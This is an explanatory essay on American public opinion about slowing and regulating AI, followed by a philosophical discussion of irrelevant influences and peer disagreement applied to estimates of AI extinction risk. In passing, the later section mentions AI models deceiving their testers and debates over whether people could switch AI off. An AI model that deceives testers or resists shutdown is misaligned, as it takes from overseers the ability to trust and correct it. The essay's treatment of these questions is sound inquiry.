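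In late 2025, Anthropic asked Americans to pick three measures from a list to ensure that AI develops in humanity's interest. Only 27 percent chose slowing AI down for safety.

| What people could pick among their top three | Share |
|---|---|
| Holding AI companies legally liable for harm | 47 percent |
| Putting safety ahead of growth | 44 percent |
| Independent watchdogs with real power | 29 percent |
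| Slowing AI development for safety | 27 percent |

People who want slower development might have left it out because they thought three other measures would do more good. So a majority of Americans favour slowing AI down, but for many of them it is a lower priority. "Slow down" is also a broad term. Someone who wants three extra months of testing before each release would pick it, and so would someone who wants a thirty-year delay.

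American political parties differ more over the pace of AI development than left and right do in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and a smaller majority of Republicans, 54 percent, said AI was developing too fast. President Trump opposes slowing it down, so Republicans may hesitate to say that it should slow, whatever they think about income equality. The parties also agreed about several goals, including human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation, but disagreed more about the environment and competition with other countries. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports that AI divides the parties much less than immigration, inflation and the economy do.

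Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 40 percent of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37 percent called it very urgent. Politicians could still ignore this demand at little risk, because few voters rank AI among their most important issues.

### Who should be in charge?

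Most Americans want the government involved in AI, though many don't trust it to handle AI well. In Anthropic's survey, 71 percent said the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans. Support ranged from 63 percent in Hawaii to 81 percent in the District of Columbia. Yet few trusted the federal government to make decisions about AI, and in the Fox News poll 63 percent lacked confidence in its ability to regulate AI properly.

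People who trust the government more, or see more risk in AI, are more likely to support regulating it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found this using a nationally representative American survey from 2023. "Digital minds" is another name for systems such as large language models. Both groups were more likely to support softer regulation, such as slowing development, as well as stronger regulation, such as banning some AI systems outright. People who had more trust in AI companies or in the technology itself were less likely to support restrictions.

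The effects of trusting the government and trusting companies can cancel out. In this invented example, trusting the government raises support for slowing AI by 10 points, and trusting companies lowers it by 10.

| Share who want to slow AI down | Trust AI companies | Don't trust AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the government | 60 percent | 70 percent |
| Don't trust the government | 50 percent | 60 percent |

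People who trust both the government and technology companies are as likely to want a slowdown as people who trust neither. The first group thinks the government would handle a slowdown well but sees less need for one, while the second sees the need but doubts the government. In Lundgren and Tallberg's data, people who trusted their government also tended to trust technology companies (a correlation of 0.44). A pollster who asked only about trust in government would therefore underestimate how much that trust increases support for a slowdown.

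Trust helps explain why some Americans want more regulation than others, but not why support is high overall. That probably depends more on people's opinion of the alternative. Someone can expect officials to regulate AI badly and still prefer that to leaving it to the companies. In Anthropic's survey, Americans trusted AI companies even less than the federal government. Gallup (2026) found that young adults in particular had become more sceptical about businesses' use of AI.

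Some people who distrust companies still don't support a new government body. In the August 2023 poll that Public Citizen lists, 82 percent of voters didn't trust technology executives to regulate themselves, but only 56 percent would support a federal agency to regulate AI. So at least 26 percent distrusted the executives without backing the agency.

Trust in government seems to matter less when people are asked only whether AI needs rules. Across the seven countries, it didn't predict whether people agreed that AI requires regulation, though it did predict how strongly they preferred government rules to company ones. Bullock and colleagues studied only Americans and asked about slowing and banning AI, which would require more of a government than unspecified "regulation" would.

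Independent experts were the most trusted group in Anthropic's survey. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine how advanced AI develops, the top three answers were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. Technology companies came fourth, and neither they nor politicians are most people's first choice. The word "scientific" may have attracted more people than the word "international" did, since Anthropic found that only 20 percent trusted international bodies. That would fit with Americans' indifference to international rules in the conjoint experiment.

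Neither major American party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither to do a good job.

### Does each fear lead to different demands?

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern about AI is the loss of jobs, including his own. He imagines self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. A pause until experts had shown that such trucks were safe would only delay his problem, since a safe truck would still replace him. Retraining or a limit on automation would help him more.

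A person who mainly fears misuse might want companies to check who uses their models and block requests for help with weapons. Someone who fears that humans will lose control of AI and go extinct needs the danger dealt with before a company builds the system, in every country that could build one. So that person would probably be keener on a pause and international rules than Theusch is.

There is only a little evidence that people reason this way. Each of Lundgren and Tallberg's three topics roughly matches a different fear: job loss for the workplace, surveillance for policing and deadly weapons for warfare.

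| Topic | Safety over innovation | Government over companies | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 12.1 | 0.6* | 2.2 |
| Policing | 11.8 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Warfare | 13.7 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

People wanted safety almost equally in all three topics, but they wanted different bodies in charge of each. International rules mattered most for warfare, where one country's weapons threaten others. People had no clear preference for government control of AI in the workplace, where companies already make the decisions. If fear of extinction works like fear of weapons, it should increase support for international rules, but this is a guess because none of the topics was about extinction.

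Liability was the most popular measure in Anthropic's list, which suggests that most people were thinking of harms such as fraud, where victims survive and can sue for compensation. People who fear extinction could still favour liability, even though nobody would be left to sue afterwards, because having to pay for small accidents might make companies more careful. But the areas where Americans most wanted government action also point to everyday harms: 56 percent chose privacy, 52 percent child safety and 49 percent liability.

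Many people who want to slow AI down are not mainly worried about AI acting on its own. In the Quinnipiac poll, 77 percent wanted companies to stop or slow AI development, while 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous agents than about humans misusing AI. So at least 44 percent (77 minus 33) wanted to stop or slow development but did not choose autonomous agents as the greater concern.

Fear seems to affect how fast people want AI to develop. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, people who expected extinction were more likely to support a pause. Anthropic's heaviest AI users were less worried about every harm and much less likely than other Americans to say that AI should slow down or stop. But 74 percent of them supported government involvement, which is about the usual rate. They also trusted every institution more than other people did, so their lower worry may not be the only reason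 for their answers.

Many people have several fears about AI at once and want something done about all of them. In the AP-NORC poll, roughly 8 in 10 adults wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers, and roughly 8 in 10 wanted it to prioritise human control of AI, so at least 6 in 10 must have wanted both. Because they didn't have to choose, the poll can't show which they would give up. A pollster could find out by asking people what they fear most about AI and then making them choose between a pause, stricter liability, retraining and checks on users.

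### Would support survive the costs?

In a Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent of Americans said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent were opposed. But 77 percent of the same people wanted companies to slow down or stop anyway, so most of them saw slower development as a benefit, not a drawback they would accept for the sake of safety.

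Losing a race to China is a more serious drawback of a slowdown, and it is Trump's reason for opposing one. In *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach to manage AI's risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Most people still chose caution when they heard the main argument against it, but they may not have believed that argument, since the question didn't say that a careful country would fall behind. Many also don't think the race is very important. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half called competing with China a highly important goal for the government's approach to AI.

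The conjoint experiment made people give up innovation to get safety, and *AI Policy Institute's The AI Safety Majority (2026)* reports a similar result for American voters. Voters chose mandatory safety and security standards whenever these were an option, and they never chose having no regulation. The institute campaigns for stricter rules and chose which alternatives voters saw, so its result is weaker evidence than the experiment's.

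None of these polls included a drawback that respondents would notice in their own lives. The most obvious is slower medical progress. In Anthropic's survey, 48 percent of Americans put curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three hopes for AI, far more than chose any other. A woman whose mother has Alzheimer's might choose "slow down" in a poll, but answer differently if she thought slowing down would delay a treatment by two years.

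People might also change their minds if they had more information. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) briefed respondents on AI's benefits and on concerns such as criminals using it to take down energy grids. A briefing makes answers better informed, but it can also steer them. This briefing described some concerns as "long term or hypothetical", which could make a danger such as extinction seem less pressing.

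A conjoint experiment could measure how long a delay to new medicines people would accept for the sake of safety, by adding that delay as a fourth feature of each proposal. For example, aiming at safety might raise support for a proposal by 12 points, while a one-year delay might lower it by 4 and a five-year delay by 15. On average, people would then accept a one-year delay in exchange for safety (12 − 4 = 8) but reject a five-year delay (12 − 15 = −3).

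## Should a belief count for less once we know what shaped it?

Finding out what shaped a belief is a reason to hold it less firmly if the influence was likely to lead people astray, but not otherwise. In the argument over whether to slow AI down, each side tries to discredit the other's views by pointing to what shaped them. Some say that safety researchers worry only because their friends do, and others say that engineers at AI companies stay calm only because their salaries depend on it. Both claims could be true, and philosophers have argued for centuries about what would follow if they were.

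### Oxford or Harvard

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. At Oxford he came to accept a distinction between analytic statements, true because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic ones, which depend on how the world is ("most bachelors rent"). He later realised that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction and those from Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. This troubled him, because having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) starts from his discomfort.

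Vavova defines an irrelevant influence as something that has affected your belief but has no bearing on whether that belief is true. The same fact can be irrelevant to one belief and relevant to another. For example, being born in San Francisco may have influenced a woman's views on gay rights without making them any more or less correct, but it is relevant to her belief about where she was born.

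Irrelevant influences are so common that if every one of them discredited the belief it shaped, we would have to give up nearly everything we think. But some clearly do discredit a belief. If you learned that a hypnotist had made you believe that Portland is the capital of Maine, you would have good reason to check a map.

### Cohen's argument, step by step

Cohen turned his worry into an argument, which Boot, in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, quotes and tries to refute. In simpler words, it runs:

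1. It isn't rational to believe one thing over a rival view when you know that you have no good reason to prefer it.
2. You have no good reason to prefer it if you can't justifiably believe that your grounds are better than those of people who hold the rival view.
3. Many people who keep the beliefs they grew up with can come to see that they hold them because of their upbringing, and not because they have better grounds.
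4. So those beliefs are irrational.

Cohen applied this to his education and to his radical egalitarian politics, which he attributed to growing up in the working-class Jewish part of Montreal rather than the upper-middle-class one. He wasn't sure the argument was sound and invited others to find the mistake.

Step 1 is hard to deny. The political theorist Brian Barry thought people in this position only needed to be less certain, but Cohen replied that a tentative belief would be irrational too. His reply matters for extinction from AI, where most people hold an estimate rather than a firm belief. Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent is already tentative, since she thinks humanity will probably survive, but she could still have no good reason for saying 20 percent instead of 2.

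Step 2 would be too strict if it demanded proof. Boot points out that Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein disagreed about the nature of physical reality and neither could prove he was right, yet Cohen didn't think either of them irrational. It would be odd if their students were irrational for believing the same things on the same grounds. Barry raised a similar case, in which two people disagree about a play. Cohen answered that you can comfortably keep your opinion if you think your judgement is better than the other person's, but you have a problem if you admit that the only difference is your background. This seems fair, and it makes the argument depend mainly on step 3.

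Boot thinks step 3 confuses what first caused a belief with what sustains it. A researcher may start worrying about AI because her flatmate does, then keep worrying because she has read the test results. People do change their minds on reflection, as Immanuel Kant did after reading David Hume. But Cohen had reflected too. He and W. V. O. Quine's students had all studied the articles on both sides, yet Cohen concluded that Quine, the leading critic at Harvard, was wrong, and the students concluded that Quine was right. Boot concedes that upbringing also affects how people reflect, and that it is therefore irrational to hold a belief from one's upbringing without any doubt.

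So step 3 is true of only some people, and the conclusion holds only for them. It is hard to work out whether you are one of them.

### When should you doubt yourself?

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that a belief's origins don't matter. If your reasons are good, you can count yourself lucky that your upbringing led you to them. Vavova answers with a thought experiment in which you watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and leave convinced that it works. Then the experimenters email to say that hidden images in the video primed half of the participants to read the data in a particular way. They can't tell you which half you were in.

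You can't reasonably reply that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you were therefore lucky enough not to be primed. Suppose that an unprimed reading of such data is right 90 percent of the time and a primed one 50 percent of the time. If you have an even chance of having been primed, your confidence should be:

0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70 percent

Vavova concludes that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken, meaning a reason that doesn't rely on the belief itself or the arguments for it. Cohen thought that Oxford and Harvard trained philosophers equally well, but their students had come to opposite beliefs about the analytic/synthetic distinction, so one of the universities must have been misleading them. He couldn't say it was Harvard without relying on his own view of the distinction, so he should have become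 less confident. If he had known that Quine, who taught at Harvard, was charismatic and that the Oxford teachers were dull, he could have suspected that Harvard's students were more likely to have been swayed by charisma, and kept his view.

A stricter rule would require you to have independent reason to think that you are reliable. The philosopher Roger White objects that it would lead to doubt about everything, because nobody can show that their whole mind works properly without using it. Vavova agrees, so her rule applies only when there is positive evidence of a mistake. White also argues that the worry about Cohen's education is really a worry about disagreement. But if a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same opinion, everyone would have a reason for doubt even though nobody disagreed.

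The independence requirement is disputed. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers counterexamples to the usual version and proposes a narrower one. Yarandi (2023) describes "gray cases", in which learning about an influence is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. In these cases the worry is a reason to investigate further.

It is also unclear what estimate a person should fall back on. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* discusses a pilot who starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. She reads her gauges, concludes that she probably does, and then hears from ground control that a lack of oxygen may have impaired her reasoning. Many philosophers think she should return to her starting estimate, whether that was 50 percent or 80 percent. Others disagree, partly because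 this advice fits badly with standard Bayesian reasoning, since before take-off she would have said that the state of her brain doesn't affect how much fuel a given gauge reading indicates.

The pilot at least has an earlier estimate she can trust. A safety researcher who suspects her surroundings distorted her view of AI may have none, because other surroundings shaped her earlier views.

### Can the same evidence justify two priors?

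Permissivism is the view that the same evidence can reasonably support more than one conclusion. If it is true, Cohen's argument loses much of its force, because you and your rival might both be reasonable. The philosopher Gideon Rosen finds it obvious that jurors can disagree about a hard case, or scientists about what killed the dinosaurs, without any of them being irrational. A permissivist could say the same of the sceptics and the worried participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, whose median estimates were 0.12 percent and 20 percent respectively. The sceptics relied more on precedent and the worried group more on theory, and perhaps there is no single rational way to weigh the two.

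Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, tests this attitude on two doctors with a very sick patient. Only two theories could explain the symptoms, one simpler and the other a slightly better fit to the data. The first doctor gives the simpler theory a 65 percent chance, and the second gives it 35 percent. Each theory calls for a different treatment, and the one for the simpler theory is excruciating. Christensen thinks the first doctor could not admit that his colleague's figure has just as much support as his own and still prescribe the excruciating treatment. In Christensen's view, he should either argue that his colleague has weighed the evidence badly or move towards her estimate.

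Opponents of permissivism hold that any body of evidence has one most rational response, though Christensen allows that this response may be a range of probabilities rather than a single number. If the evidence about AI is thin, the most rational answer might be something like "between 0.1 and 20 percent", and both groups' figures would then be more precise than the evidence supports.

The doctors' case shows that permissivism about belief is little help with a shared decision, though it doesn't refute permissivism. A government can't both pause AI development and let it continue, just as the doctors can't give both treatments. Vavova adds that even a permissivist has to worry about irrelevant influences, because a person's background can make her break her own standards. For example, an engineer breaks his own standards if he wants hard data before he believes that AI is dangerous but accepts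 his chief executive's word that it is safe.

### When equals disagree

Christensen's best-known example is a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic work out how much each person owes, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Each should now think the two answers are about equally likely.

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) defends a general version, the equal weight view. Elga calls someone your peer on a question if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be wrong if you disagreed about it. Suppose that you and a peer judge a long series of horse races by eye, and that whenever you disagree you are 70 percent confident that you are right. After 100 disagreements, you would conclude that you had been right about 70 times and were the better judge, without checking a single result. Elga thinks this is absurd and concludes that you should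 have given your peer's judgement the same weight as your own from the start.

Equal weight doesn't settle what two people should think about AI, even if they are peers. Halfway between 20 percent and 0.12 percent is about 10 percent. But if they take the midpoint on a scale of multiples, using odds of 1 to 4 and 1 to 832, they get:

√(1/4 × 1/832) ≈ 1/58, or about 1.7 percent

People who disagree about extinction may not be peers anyway, because they tend to disagree about related questions too, such as how fast technology spreads and how far to trust a theoretical argument. Elga imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion, however clever Beth is. Elga uses such cases to show that his view doesn't force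 us to suspend judgement on everything controversial.

The drawback is that people end up deferring mostly to those who already think as they do. Elga accepts this, though he adds that his view still calls for far more deference than most people show. The drawback is serious for AI, because if a person's surroundings gave her the whole cluster of beliefs, she would be using some of those beliefs to protect the others.

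Other philosophers reject equal weight outright. Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, objects that, on this view, two people who have both reasoned badly could become reasonable just by splitting the difference. He thinks the right response depends on the original evidence as well as on who disagrees. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that many philosophers don't believe the equal weight view, so anyone who does should become less sure of it. According to *More hope for conciliationism* (2025), the broader idea that we should move a long way towards our peers has had a mostly negative reception. Christensen joked in an interview with 3:16 AM that he is probably a bit more confident in this idea than the idea itself allows.

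### The researcher, the engineer and the receptionist

A safety researcher in Berkeley might put the risk of extinction at 20 percent, a start-up engineer at 0.1 percent, and Dana, the invented receptionist in Ohio, at 2 percent, though she cares more about her rent. Each person's background could explain their estimate, but it also contains something relevant to whether the estimate is right.

| | Irrelevant influence | Relevant experience |
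|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Friends and an employer who expect her to worry | Has seen AI models deceive their testers |
| Engineer | Shares in his company, and colleagues who mock "doomers" | Has seen how often AI products fail in ordinary use |
| Dana | The few stories about AI that reached her phone | Has paid a higher rent since March |

People who hear one side of a case far more often than the other tend to become too sure of it. The researcher can know this without having any opinion about AI, and Nuño Sempere has made this complaint about her community, so she has independent reason to think her 20 percent is too high. The engineer can likewise know that people are slow to believe things that would reduce their income and status, which gives him independent reason to think his 0.1 percent is too low. Neither learns from this how far to move their estimate. What the researcher saw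 in her tests and what the engineer saw go wrong for his customers still count for as much as they did before.

Dana's case is different because she has both an estimate and a priority. Her 2 percent estimate is based on very little, and different headlines might have made it 10 percent. But her rent is the reason for her belief that rent is her most pressing problem, not an irrelevant influence on it. If her landlord hadn't raised her rent, she would rightly have ranked her problems differently. Her background could still mislead her about which problem matters most for the country, since most people aren't in her situation.

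None of the three can win the argument by explaining what shaped the others' views. If the engineer would be calm whether or not AI was dangerous, his calm has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it isn't evidence of safety or danger and shouldn't change anyone's estimate. Similarly, showing that the researcher worries because of her friends removes one reason for concern, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe.

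### Ten colleagues or one source?

A warning doesn't become stronger each time a colleague repeats it, but colleagues who judge for themselves do add evidence. Suppose that ten of the researcher's colleagues tell her that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, and that each would be twice as likely to say so if it were true. If they reached their opinions independently, the combined likelihood ratio is:

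2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1

If nine of them are only repeating the first, it is 2 to 1.

Most real groups fall in between, because people check what they hear before they pass it on. Suppose that each of the nine examined the first colleague's reasoning, and would have agreed with it 90 percent of the time if the danger were real and 60 percent of the time if it weren't. Each agreement then has a ratio of 1.5, and if they would all miss different mistakes, the total is:

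2 × 1.5⁹ ≈ 77 to 1

The table applies these ratios to the median estimates of the two groups in the adversarial collaboration.

| Estimate before hearing the ten | All repeat one source | Nine check the first | All independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 33 percent | 95 percent | 99.6 percent |
| 0.12 percent | 0.24 percent | 8.5 percent | 55 percent |

The same arithmetic applies to reassurance. Ten engineers who dismiss the danger because their founder does have given one opinion between them. A listener who halves their odds of AI ending humanity after hearing the first engineer shouldn't halve them again for the other nine.

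Elga relies on independence when he argues that 99 peers who disagree with you should far outweigh your own judgement. If each has a 60 percent chance of being right and they judge separately, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time, but that falls to 60 percent if they all copy one person, however many there are. Peers can know one another's work and still be independent, as long as their mistakes are unrelated. Ten people who have never met can make the same mistake if they all learned about AI from the same book.

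### What can a person do about it?

Partial deference means moving some of the way towards someone else's view. Elga recommends doing so in proportion to how likely you would have thought that person to be right, before you considered the question yourself. Suppose that Dana, at 2 percent, meets the researcher, at 20 percent, and thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the researcher's figure is the better one. A simple weighted average gives:

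0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 2 = 14.6 percent

The weakness is the 70 percent, because Dana's surroundings probably shaped whom she trusted when she settled on it. If she had met the engineer first, she might have ended up below 2 percent.

Seeking independent judgements reduces the risk that people are just repeating one another. People can write down their estimates before they hear anyone else's, and ask critics from another field or country to look at the same evidence. But on a specialised subject, those who know enough to have a useful opinion have usually read the same authors and met the same people. Someone with no connection to them may be independent mainly because she knows little about AI.

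If a forecaster has a good track record, her upbringing hardly matters. Christensen describes two meteorologists who compare their Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. If humanity is still here in 2100, a forecast that gave extinction by then a 20 percent chance will score 0.04, and one that gave it 0.12 percent will score about 0.000001. If AI has killed everyone, nobody will be left to calculate the scores. So only the sceptics could see this forecast count in their favour, whichever side had reasoned better. Shorter-term forecasts about AI's abilities do get scored, but someone who predicts those well may still be bad at predicting whether AI will turn on us.

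The remaining option is to ignore who believes what and argue the case directly. Arguments about whether AI can deceive its developers, or whether people could switch it off, don't depend on where anyone went to college. Cohen tried to settle his own question this way and ended up with the view his education had given him. The hand-picked sceptics of 2023 hardly changed their views either. White's point about graduate students, as Vavova reports it, also applies here. Clever and articulate people can make a compelling case for a false view. A newcomer who spends a month in Berkeley listening to the best arguments for worry should therefore spend some time with the best arguments against it.
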